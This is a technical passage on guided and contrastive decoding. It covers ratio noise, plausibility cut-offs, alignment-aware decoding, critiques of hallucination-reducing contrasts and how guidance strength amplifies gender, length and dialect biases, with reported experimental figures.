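At γ = 5, the formula multiplies each aligned probability by the fourth power of its ratio, which is 256 for C and 8.2 for B. The difference outweighs B's initial lead of 16.5 to one. C overtakes B at a γ of about 4.3.

C's 65 percent share is correct if its ratio reflects the reward, but that share depends heavily on the reference model's estimate of 0.01 for C. Suppose the correct reference probabilities were 0.02 for C and 0.38 for B, a change of one percentage point each. B's ratio would rise only from 1.69 to 1.74, but C's would halve, and C's share at γ = 5 would fall from 65 to 10 percent.

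### Why the ratios of rare tokens are noisy

If we estimated probabilities by counting which tokens followed a phrase on 10,000 occasions, a token with probability 0.39 would turn up about 3,900 times, give or take around 1 percent. A token with probability 0.0001 would turn up once on average, but could easily turn up twice or never. Neural networks share information between similar phrases instead of counting like this, but they also have little evidence about rare tokens.

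Alignment training makes the problem worse because it uses relatively little data. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) point out that if the reference model gives a token a very small probability, even a tiny absolute increase during training produces a large ratio. Such an increase may be a side effect of training on other tokens.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, work out when division reduces errors and when it adds to them. They compare each model's logits with those of a hypothetical perfect model. In the notation used here, the error of the guided logits is

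γ × (numerator's error) − (γ−1) × (divisor's error)

Suppose the numerator's errors have standard deviation ε and the divisor's are twice as large. If the divisor's error on every token is exactly twice the numerator's and in the same direction, the errors cancel completely at γ = 2. If the errors are independent, the combined error is 2.8ε at γ = 2 and 9.4ε at γ = 5. Autoguidance also requires the two models to have compatible errors, and here that requirement applies to single tokens.

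An aligned model starts as a copy of its reference, so it inherits most of the reference's errors. In the formula, an inherited error e contributes γe − (γ−1)e = e, so guidance doesn't change it. But an error that alignment training added appears only in the numerator, so guidance multiplies it by γ.

### Tokens that both models expect

The opposite problem affects tokens that are obviously right. Suppose the text so far ends in "Hong", and "Kong" has probability 0.99 in the numerator and 0.98 in the divisor. Its ratio is only 1.01. An irrelevant token with probabilities 0.001 and 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, so if we choose tokens by the ratio alone, we pick it over "Kong", even though both distributions make "Kong" nearly certain.

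The general formula is less vulnerable because it also includes the numerator's probability. At γ = 2, "Kong" is still about a hundred times as likely as the irrelevant token, but by γ = 5 the irrelevant token is nearly ten times as likely as "Kong".

### The plausibility cut-off

Li, Holtzman and colleagues dealt with both problems in contrastive decoding by discarding improbable tokens before computing any ratios. Their method chooses each token as follows:

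1. Run the large expert model and the small amateur model on the text so far.
2. Take the probability of the expert's most likely token and multiply it by a fixed threshold, usually 0.1.
3. Discard every token whose probability under the expert is below the result.
4. Score each remaining token by the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's.
5. Extend the text with high-scoring tokens, and repeat.

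The cut-off rises and falls with the expert's highest token probability. After "Hong", a token needs a probability of at least 0.099 to pass, so only "Kong" does. At the start of a story, where the most likely word might have a probability of 0.05, every word above 0.005 passes, and the ratio can affect which one is chosen.

In the three-token example, the cut-off is 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.066. This removes C, and B then gets over 99 percent at γ = 5. With a threshold of 0.05, the cut-off would be 0.033, and C would remain and get its 65 percent. The cut-off only excludes tokens that are improbable enough, and doesn't make C's ratio any more accurate.

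The threshold also stops the contrast from correcting a mistake when the model is very confident in it. With a threshold of 0.1, if the most likely token has a probability above 10/11, or about 0.91, the others share less than 1/11, so none of them can reach a tenth of its probability. The most likely token is then the only one left, whatever the ratios are.

### Alignment by ratio alone

The strongest evidence for scoring by a ratio in alignment comes from Berdoz and colleagues. Their method, alignment-aware decoding, follows the five steps above with the aligned model as the expert and its reference model as the amateur. It always picks the surviving token with the highest ratio, as if γ were infinite.

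The argument starts from the fact that the log-ratio of an ideally aligned model to its reference model is its reward. Suppose answer 1 has a higher reward than answer 2, but the reference model is twenty times as likely to give answer 2. If training multiplies the relative probability of answer 1 by ten, the aligned model is still twice as likely to give answer 2. Choosing the answer with the higher ratio gives answer 1.

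Choosing tokens by the ratio treats the reference model's probabilities as a bias to remove. It also removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the cut-off alone has to keep the text fluent and limit the damage from a flawed reward.

Berdoz and colleagues used DPO to train four models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on 10 percent of the training data in six datasets of preferences between pairs of answers. For four of the datasets, they trained a separate reward model, called the oracle, on all of the training data and used it to score the answers to new prompts. For the other two, they used existing reward models.

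They compared alignment-aware decoding with four alternatives. Two were greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, from the reference model and from the aligned model. The third sampled two answers from the aligned model and let a weaker reward model, trained on the same 10 percent of the data, pick one. The fourth was emulated fine-tuning with the reference model also serving as the base, which makes it the tilted distribution, apparently at γ = 4. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about general instructions:

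| Method | Average oracle reward | Wins for alignment-aware decoding against it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, reference model | 0.58 | 86 |
| Greedy, aligned model | 0.68 | 86 |
| Best of two answers | 0.85 | 85 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 1.04 | 83 |
| Alignment-aware decoding | 2.21 | – |

Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing the divisor, the 8-billion-parameter model's own reference, with a small general-purpose Llama model lowered the average reward on one dataset from 5.90 to 2.79 or less, close to the 2.55 of greedy decoding.

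The advantage was smaller when training could change all of the model's weights. The main experiments used LoRA, a technique that needs less compute because it trains only small added matrices. With full training, emulated fine-tuning scored higher than the method in three of twelve combinations, and best-of-two did in one. The method gave mixed results with models trained by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, and the paper restricts its claim to DPO.

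Two results for alignment-aware decoding fit the idea that noisy ratios are a danger. With only 1 percent of one dataset for training, the method had a lower average reward than best-of-two, but with 5 percent or more its reward was clearly higher. When beam search was used to find texts with a higher total ratio, the reward fell as the search widened. Ignoring the ratio whenever the next token was highly predictable, as "Kong" is after "Hong", prevented this fall.

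### What a reward model can judge

If one answer's reward exceeds another's by d, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−d). The reward gap of 1.53 between alignment-aware decoding and greedy decoding from the aligned model therefore predicts a preference of about 82 percent, close to the measured win rate of 86 percent.

These scores do show that the method increases what DPO trained the model to increase, even on new prompts. If the ratios had been mostly noise, the scores would probably have fallen. But the oracle learned from the same dataset as the aligned model, so a flaw in the data would affect both. If the data favored longer answers, for example, the method would produce longer answers and the oracle would score them higher.

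The oracle is also imperfect on its own dataset, matching the recorded preference in 76.2 percent of new UltraFeedback pairs. It may be less accurate on the output of alignment-aware decoding, because those pairs contain ordinary answers, while the decoding selects tokens for having unusual ratios.

Fortunately, Berdoz and colleagues also used other judges. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a dataset called Skywork, we can compare three of them. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that alignment-aware decoding won:

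| Compared with | Reward model | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, reference model | 74 | 77 | 71.7 |
| Greedy, aligned model | 72 | 76 | 58.7 |
| Best of two answers | 74 | 75 | 73.5 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 68 | 73 | 70.8 |

All three judges preferred alignment-aware decoding, but people preferred it by a much smaller margin over greedy decoding from the aligned model, which an operator would otherwise use. Forty people made 502 judgments. If each comparison received about a quarter of these, their 58.7 percent preference rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is barely distinguishable from an even split. People also ranked best-of-two last of the five methods, while the reward model ranked it third.

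With the smallest Qwen model, trained on a dataset called Nectar, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding from the aligned model in 84 percent of comparisons according to the reward model, but in only 44 percent according to GPT-4. With two larger public models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding 71.5 and 75.2 percent of the time according to GPT-4-turbo. A gain measured only by a reward model is therefore a reason to ask people, but its size is weak evidence of how strongly they will agree.

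### Gains that did not come from the contrast

Contrastive decoding became popular for models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't there, perhaps because they rely on which objects usually appear together. *Visual contrastive decoding* runs the model once with the image and once with a noisy version of it, then divides the first distribution by the second, usually at γ = 2. With the noisy image, the model should rely mostly on its expectations, so dividing should remove their influence.

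*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested this on POPE, a benchmark with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have "yes" as the right answer. On one set of questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding said "yes" only 39.2 percent of the time and had an accuracy of 87.1 percent. Visual contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers to 46.4 percent and accuracy to 88.6 percent. On a harder set, where the model already said "yes" too often, the method raised the share of "yes" answers from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

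This happened because the model mostly answered "no" when given a noisy image, so dividing by that distribution favoured "yes" whether or not the object was there. Yin and colleagues got similar gains from methods unrelated to the image. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model from 86.7 to 90.2 percent, compared with 89.2 for visual contrastive decoding.

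The plausibility cut-off was a second source of false gains. Many papers had compared contrastive decoding with plain sampling, which sometimes picks a less likely answer. In one example, the model gave "no", the right answer, a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so plain sampling picks the wrong answer almost one time in eleven. With a threshold of 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12 percent, which removes "yes" and makes sampling identical to greedy decoding.

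Yin and colleagues applied the cut-off without any contrast to three models and three sets of questions. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The average gain was 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for visual contrastive decoding. They conclude that the cut-off explains nearly all of the gain, but by these figures it explains about two thirds. Their results with greedy decoding are more damaging to visual contrastive decoding. On captions, where there is no "yes" or "no" to favour, it increased a measure of invented objects from 21.6 to 25.4.

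*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) reports a wider test with newer models. The test also included self-introspective decoding, which divides by the same model restricted to the parts of the image it pays least attention to. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the image, so lower is better. All the methods with a cut-off used a threshold of 0.1.

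| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding produced the fewest captions with invented objects on every model. On the two newer models, adding a contrast to the cut-off made the captions worse.

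Bendre and colleagues then replaced the log-ratio with random noise of the same average size and spread, and neither contrast did noticeably better than the noise. On LLaVA, the visual contrast scored 57.2 percent (lower is better), compared with 51.4 for its matched noise. Self-introspective decoding scored 51.8 percent, compared with 51.5 for its matched noise. The noise also scored about two points better than the cut-off alone, which scored 53.4. Noise shouldn't improve on the cut-off, so differences of that size are probably chance.

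For the yes-or-no questions, they replaced the log-ratio with a single constant that favoured "yes" equally for every image. The best constant gave 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 85.5 for greedy decoding and 85.9 for the best of three contrastive methods. They chose it using the test questions, so its accuracy is slightly overstated. But setting the constant to each method's average shift, with no tuning, also beat two of the three methods and came within about 0.1 points of the third.

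The reason may be that the divisor still contained too much information about the object. Bendre and colleagues trained simple classifiers on LLaVA's internal activations to detect whether the object was in the image, and these did well above chance even when the model saw the noisy image. Information in both predictions cancels when we divide them, and what remained was mostly a general push towards "yes". The visual contrast pushed 96.5 percent of the model's wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes".

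### Confident errors and layer contrasts

Other methods, of which DoLa is the best known, contrast two layers of a single model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and we can turn the output of an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by an earlier layer's should amplify what the later layers add, which may include factual knowledge.

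*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether DoLa could correct confident errors, meaning wrong answers to factual questions where the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 95 percent. These errors are relevant to alignment because they were 10 to 35 times as common in instruction-tuned models as in their base models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa reduced them from 324 to 297 (8.3 percent) while keeping 97.1 percent of the correct answers. It did slightly better than the other methods tested, such as sampling ten answers and taking the most common one.

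That result looks worse when we account for how common each kind of answer is. The test used equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers, but in ordinary use the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 4,996 confident correct answers and 596 confident errors. At the test's rates, DoLa would remove about 49 of those errors and lose about 145 of the correct answers.

Huang and colleagues also tried 24 combinations of layer and strength on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among the settings they list, those that kept at least 97 percent of the correct answers fixed no more than 2 percent of the errors. One setting on Mistral-7B fixed 11 percent of the errors but lost 8 percent of the correct answers. The worst setting, on a Qwen model, kept only 1 percent of the correct answers, and the typical rank of the right token fell from 7th to 4,533rd. Their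 formula for these contrasts has no plausibility cut-off, which may be why some settings failed so badly. But a cut-off of 0.1 would remove every competitor to a token with 95 percent of the probability, leaving little room to correct such errors.

### When the kind of error matters

Contrastive decoding can also improve on greedy decoding. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) tested four versions on three models that answer questions about sound. The most successful was audio-aware decoding, which divides the model's distribution by the distribution the same model gives without the recording, at γ = 2.

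It raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 69.6 to 82.7 percent on a perception test and from 45.1 to 54.3 percent on a reasoning test. The other two models gained only 1.1 and 2.6 points on the perception test, and both lost about a point or more on a third test. DoLa was less consistent. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni's perception score to 76.4 percent but lowered Audio Flamingo 3's from 74.2 to 67.4 percent.

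To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. They then measured how many of each type became correct, averaged over audio-aware decoding and a version that uses distorted sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the results were:

| Type of error | Share of errors (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims there is no recording | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Guesses or declines to answer | 35.6 | 34.2 |
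| Gives reasons for a wrong answer | not above 35.6 | 22.8 |
| Asserts a wrong answer without reasons | not above 35.6 | 19.1 |

The last two types together made up the remaining 34.2 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors and nearly all the errors of the other two models, which explains why those models gained so little. In those models too, the method corrected only about 18 to 24 percent of such errors.

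The pattern again comes from the divisor. Without a recording, Qwen2.5-Omni tends to begin with words such as "Hmm" or "Sorry", so dividing by its distribution makes those openings less likely. Among answers that would have claimed there was no recording, 56.0 percent became correct when the division changed the first token, compared with 10.5 percent when it didn't. Among answers with faulty reasoning, changing the first token made almost no difference to accuracy.

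These gains are real, but they may not require a second model. If most of the benefit comes from avoiding "Hmm" and "Sorry", a fixed penalty on those tokens might achieve much of it with half the computation. Lin and colleagues recommend checking which errors a model makes on a small sample before adding a second prediction.

### Controls for a claimed gain

Each of these false or doubtful gains suggests a control experiment. A claim that dividing by a second model improves the output should survive all of the following:

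1. **Greedy decoding.** Run the numerator alone and always take its most likely token. If this does as well, the gain came from reducing randomness.
2. **The cut-off without the contrast.** Keep the same threshold, temperature and sampling method, but leave out the ratio. With greedy decoding this changes nothing, because the most likely token always survives, so a method that beats greedy decoding has already passed.
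3. **A matched constant shift.** Replace the log-ratio with its average for each type of answer, measured on separate examples. For yes-or-no questions, this is one number added to the logit of "yes". For a safety method, it could be a number added to the tokens that usually begin a refusal, chosen to give the same overall refusal rate. The contrast is useful only if it picks the right requests to refuse better than the constant does.
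4. **Equal compute.** Give the numerator alone the computation that the second model would use, for example to generate two answers and choose between them.

Alignment-aware decoding passes the first two controls and, on most of the datasets, the fourth. None of its baselines is a constant shift. Both reward models and people may favour longer answers, so a natural constant shift to compare against would lower the logit of the token that ends the answer until greedy answers are as long as those from alignment-aware decoding.

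The equal-compute control depends on how well we can choose between answers. Berdoz and colleagues also let the oracle pick the best of several samples, which gives sampling an unfair advantage because the same oracle scores the results. On two datasets, the best of 50 answers still scored below alignment-aware decoding. On Skywork, the best of four matched it, using about twice the computation.

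## When a ratio amplifies attributes nobody asked for

People choose a numerator and a divisor with one trait in mind, but the log-ratio depends on every difference between the two models. For example, visual contrastive decoding pushed answers towards "yes" whether or not the object was there. In image generation, researchers have mostly studied gender and race. A prompt such as "a photo of a lawyer" specifies neither, but guidance can change the share of images that show women.

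### Two groups treated as single outcomes

Suppose that without guidance a prompt produces men 60 percent of the time and women 40 percent. If we ignore all other differences between the images, there are only two outcomes. Dividing the share of men by the share of women gives the odds, and the general formula becomes

tilted odds = (numerator odds)^γ ÷ (divisor odds)^(γ−1)

The numerator odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If the divisor produces men and women equally often, its odds are 1, so at γ = 5 the tilted odds are 1.5⁵ = 7.6, which is 88 percent men. Other divisors give very different results for the same prompt:

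| Men : women in the divisor | Tilted, γ = 2 | Tilted, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 69 : 31 | 88 : 12 |
| 40 : 60 | 77 : 23 | 97 : 3 |
| 60 : 40 | 60 : 40 | 60 : 40 |
| 70 : 30 | 49 : 51 | 20 : 80 |

The share of men grows if it is larger in the numerator than in the divisor, whichever group is the majority. In the last row, men are the majority in both models, but guidance makes them a minority. In classifier-free guidance, the divisor is the same model without the prompt, so the result depends on whether men are more common in the prompt's images than in the model's images overall.

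### The condition for real images

Real images of men don't all have the same ratio of numerator to divisor, so we have to average over them. The tilted distribution is the numerator times ratio^(γ−1), which gives

tilted odds = numerator odds × (average of ratio^(γ−1) for men) ÷ (average of ratio^(γ−1) for women)

with both averages taken over the numerator's images. At any one strength, guidance leaves the shares unchanged if these two averages are equal. For the shares to stay the same at every strength, the ratio must have the same distribution in both groups.

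Raising γ can change the balance between men and women even when both groups have the same average log-ratio. Suppose the log-ratio follows a bell curve with the same mean in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 for men and 0.5 for women. At γ = 3, the average of the squared ratio is 4.5 times as large for men, so an even split becomes 82 to 18. This happens because more images of men have very high ratios, and these images get most of the weight as γ rises.

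### Guidance bias and model bias

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, developed a method from this condition. They noticed that researchers usually measure fairness at a single guidance strength, although users can change it. They therefore split the total bias in a group's share into two parts:

total bias = (share at γ − share at the reference strength) + (share at the reference strength − target share)

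The first part is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. The reference strength is γ = 1 for an ordinary model, or the strength at which developers debiased the model if they have already done so. The target could be equal shares or the shares in the training data.

In the first row of the table above, the target is equal shares, and men are 38 points over it at γ = 5. Guidance bias accounts for 28 of those points and model bias for 10. The two biases can also have opposite signs. In the last row, the guidance bias is −40 points, which more than cancels the model bias of 10.

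Kim and colleagues prove that if the guidance ratio has the same distribution in every group at every noise level, the tilted distribution has the same group shares at every strength. They adapted this condition from a fairness criterion for classifiers called Strong Demographic Parity. The proof uses the odds formula. Equal distributions have equal averages, so the averages in the formula cancel.

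The theorem applies to the tilted distribution, but guided samplers generally don't draw from it. Kim and colleagues extend the result to a sampler's actual output only when the images follow a bell curve and the logarithm of the guidance function is linear in the image. For real networks, they treat the condition as approximate, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

### Two repairs

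Their method, StayFair, has one version for each kind of guidance. For classifier guidance, which relies on a separate classifier, they add a penalty to the classifier's training:

1. Take noisy training images with the same label, such as "smiling", at similar noise levels, and split them by gender.
2. Run the classifier on all of them.
3. Pair the images of men with those of women so that the paired outputs and noise levels differ as little as possible in total.
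4. Add the remaining difference in outputs to the training loss.

This pushes the classifier towards giving the two groups the same distribution of outputs, and not only the same average.

Classifier-free guidance has no classifier to retrain, so StayFair changes the divisor instead. The divisor normally gets an empty prompt, which the model represents as a set of numbers called an embedding. StayFair shifts that embedding along the direction from "female" to "male", or the other way:

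shifted empty prompt = empty prompt + α × (male − female) ÷ ‖male − female‖

A shift towards "male" makes the divisor produce more men, and because we divide by it, the guided images contain fewer men. In the two-outcome example, we aim to move the divisor to 60:40 so that guidance doesn't change the prompt's 60:40 split.

The right α differs between prompts. One variant searches for the value that gives about the same shares at the lowest and highest strengths. A variant that needs less compute generates five images at each of those two strengths, counts the women, and looks up α in a table built from other prompts.

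### How well the repairs worked

Kim and colleagues tested the first repair on a generator of small face images. They sampled at eight strengths from γ = 0 to 13, with 256 images per strength and six random seeds. They measured guidance bias by the range, which is the highest share of women at any strength minus the lowest.

| Classifier | Range for "smiling" (points) | Range for "blond hair" (points) |
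|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6 | 39.2 |
| Trained on balanced groups | 11.0 | 32.9 |
| Trained to do well on its worst group | 11.9 | 29.2 |
| StayFair | 3.5 | 12.4 |

FID also improved over the standard classifier, from 17.99 to 16.66 for "smiling" and from 22.70 to 19.68 for "blond hair". Kim and colleagues say the two older debiasing methods did worse because neither makes the classifier's output distributions match.

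These ranges include γ = 0, where the classifier has no influence and the sampler draws faces in general. Part of the 39.2 points is therefore the ordinary effect of asking for blond hair, because most of the blond people in the dataset are women. StayFair suppresses that effect too, keeping the share of women near its level among all faces. That is an improvement if the target is the share of women among all faces rather than among blond people in the data.

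For the second repair, they used the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an" followed by one of 33 occupations. They generated 100 images at each of five strengths, with three seeds, and labelled gender automatically. On the image generator FLUX.2, StayFair reduced the average range from 15.9 to 8.4 points, while a score for how well images match their prompts hardly changed. The total bias on FLUX.2 fell by a similar number of points, but it was much larger to begin with. The table shows the gap between the share of women and 50 percent at the worst strength, averaged over occupations:

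| Model | Strengths tested (γ) | Ordinary guidance (points) | StayFair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 | 36.6 |
| FLUX.2 | 1 to 5 | 44.3 | 36.0 |

A gap of 36 points means a split of 86 to 14, so most of the imbalance remains, because StayFair does not change the model bias. The gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may look small partly because testing began at γ = 2.5. In a simpler experiment with coloured digits, about two thirds of the shift happened between the two lowest strengths.

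The second repair also worked less well beyond the main setting. For four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3, the range fell only from 20.2 to 16.0 points. For gender, using four prompt wordings on the same model, it fell from 9.9 to 7.8 points with the full search and to 8.6 with the lookup table, which had no data for the tested prompts. A wrong α can push the shares too far or in the wrong direction.

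Another way to reduce guidance bias is to give the divisor the same prompt as the numerator, as autoguidance does. Kim and colleagues tried a related method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method had the smallest range, 6.4 points, but its images matched their prompts less well, scoring 25.4 compared with 27.6 for both StayFair and ordinary guidance.

### A biased divisor produces the opposite bias

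An experiment with coloured digits gives the clearest evidence that the guidance determines the direction of the change. Kim and colleagues trained an image model on red and green digits, with the share of red ranging from 20 to 80 percent depending on the digit. They trained one classifier on the same data and another on data with the shares reversed. When they steered the image model with each classifier in turn, the colour shares moved in opposite directions.

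Large image models show a related effect. Under the two-outcome formula, guidance raises the share of women for prompts that start above the divisor's share and lowers it for prompts that start below, so the point where the change switches direction estimates the divisor's share. Kim and colleagues tested 25 occupations in four wordings each and estimated this point at 61 percent women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63 percent for FLUX.2. For an occupation that starts at 55 percent women, the share of women would therefore tend to fall as γ rises, even though women start as the majority.

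This suggests that both models draw more women than men without a prompt, and that dividing by such a distribution favours men. On FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2 percent of prompts for occupations where most US workers are men, but in only 39.6 percent of those where most are women. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0 and 70.8 percent.

To test the explanation, the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards "male". The switching point moved to 52 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 50 percent on FLUX.2, and the asymmetry shrank on both. The switching point is only a rough estimate of the divisor's share. In the digit experiment it was 45 percent, although exactly half of the training images were red.

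Kim and colleagues suspect that the excess of women in the divisor is a by-product of efforts to rebalance the models during training. They couldn't check because the training data aren't public. If they are right, the rebalancing changed the images generated without a prompt more than the images for each occupation, which made the guided images less balanced.

### Why debiasing at one strength fails at another

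The two-outcome formula also explains why a model balanced at one strength can be unbalanced at others, because each γ combines the numerator and divisor differently. Suppose the divisor produces 40 percent men, and developers adjust the numerator until the guided output is 50:50 at γ = 5. The numerator then has to produce about 42 percent men. That is also the guided output at γ = 1, where the divisor has no effect. At γ = 10, the same two models give 60 percent men.

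Kim and colleagues measured this drift on two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been balanced for gender at γ = 7.5, one by fine-tuning and the other by UCE, a method that edits the layers connecting the prompt to the image. They also tried to fix the drift by debiasing at random strengths, or by making a separate debiased model for each strength.

| Approach | Range with fine-tuning (points) | Range with UCE (points) |
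|---|---|---|
| Debiased at γ = 7.5 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Debiased at random strengths | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| A separate model for each strength | 17.9 | 30.6 |
| Debiased at γ = 7.5, then StayFair | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Separate models didn't help much because each had its own remaining bias, sometimes in opposite directions. Fine-tuning at random strengths reduced the range but raised the average total bias from 14.1 to 16.5 points. StayFair keeps the debiased model's prediction at γ = 7.5 and changes only the guidance it adds or removes to reach another strength. This reduced the range without raising the average bias.

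### Other measurements of guidance bias

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained image models on data with a known bias. In one dataset, nearly all the faces labelled "young" were women and nearly all those labelled "old" were men. In another, most images of each digit had a particular background colour. The share of generated images that followed the bias rose with the strength γ. It was lower than in the training data at low strengths with few sampling steps, and higher at high strengths.

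Their explanation is that strong guidance pulls samples towards the average image of a class, which usually shows the majority group. If two classes are equally common and have opposite biases, the divisor is balanced, and this explanation predicts the same result as the one based on the divisor's share. The predictions differ when the divisor is unbalanced. Kim and colleagues saw guidance shrink the majority in many occupations, which supports the explanation based on the divisor.

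Roos and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the number of sampling steps. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent and generally rose with more steps. The share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1 to 1.3 percent. An image quality score stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. Measurements of guidance bias therefore have to keep the number of steps fixed, since otherwise they mix the effects of guidance and step count.

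In September 2026, a separate group, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, tested StayFair on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A prompt passed if its gap from an even split was at most 10 points at every guidance strength tested. StayFair reduced the largest gap from about 42 to 21 points for lawyers and from 46 to 39 for librarians, but both prompts still failed. The gap for scientists was too close to the limit to tell whether the prompt passed, with or without StayFair. The group estimated the gaps with a small model trained to imitate the generator, and the margins of about 5 points don't include the small model's errors in imitating it.

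### The objection from mismatched captions

Some reports of amplified bias compare a model's images with its training data, which can mislead. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. Across 62 occupations, the generated images were on average 12.6 points further from an even gender split than the training images.

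Much of this gap came from the way people write captions. They tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68 percent of captions for images of female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. A prompt that just says "mechanic" resembles the captions without gender, and a larger share of those images show men. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with better-matched texts:

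| Comparison | Measured amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without explicit gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the gender and the model follows them. For captions that don't state it, the figure was 2.05 points.

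This objection is strong against claims that a model exaggerates its training data. It doesn't apply to guidance bias in the same way. Guidance bias is measured by comparing the same model on the same prompt at two guidance strengths, and any mismatch with the captions is present in both. But the result suggests that amplification matters most for short prompts, which leave the model to fill in details such as gender. People often write such prompts, so testing only with detailed ones could miss the problem.

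### Length in preference ratios

In language models, the attribute could be the length of an answer. For an attribute with a numerical value, the general formula gives the rate at which its average changes:

change in average length per unit of γ = covariance of length and log-ratio

with the covariance taken over complete outputs to one prompt, drawn from the tilted distribution at the current γ. If longer answers tend to have higher log-ratios, raising γ makes answers longer. At γ = 1, the relevant outputs are the aligned model's own answers.

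*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured how answer length relates to the log-ratio of a DPO-trained model to its reference, using 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on dialogue and summaries. On answers from the preference data, the log-ratio had little or no relation to length. On the trained model's own answers, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the log-ratio's variance, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68.

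We should therefore expect longer answers when γ rises above 1. The prediction is rough, because the measurement pooled answers to different prompts and the formula applies to whole outputs, not to token-level guidance. But it agrees with the same study's finding that models trained with a smaller β, the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference, wrote longer answers. Under the ideal assumptions, lowering β has the same effect as raising γ.

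A small difference between preferred and rejected examples can become a large one in the output, even before anyone applies guidance. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet the DPO model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes the same problem when the log-ratio is used to choose between finished answers. The answers with the higher log-ratio were longer than the rejected ones by 1,031 on average, and subtracting a penalty proportional to length brought the difference to −21. Guidance also favours a high log-ratio, but neither this paper nor Park and colleagues varied γ during generation, so they don't show how much longer answers get at a particular γ.

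### Dialect in toxicity ratios

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on dialect directly, at several strengths, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tested several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One of them, GeDi, is a relative of *DExperts* that adjusts the main model's token probabilities using a smaller model trained on comments labelled for toxicity.

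Researchers measured the model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Perplexity is higher when a model gives the text less probability per token. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, it rose to almost 400 times as high. The model then gave a typical token of African-American English about one four-hundredth of the probability it gave a typical token of White-aligned English.

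This happened because annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often labeled harmless comments in it as toxic, and because many toxic comments mention minority groups to attack them. A model trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of those groups as signs of toxicity. Harmless text in African-American English therefore gets a lower ratio than harmless text in White-aligned English, so stronger steering suppresses it more.

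Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when Xu and colleagues asked them to compare detoxified continuations of 100 tweets with the original GPT-2's. They found the detoxified text less toxic, but also less fluent and more often off topic when the prompt was in African-American English. They judged GeDi's continuations to be more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often for those prompts as for prompts in White-aligned English.

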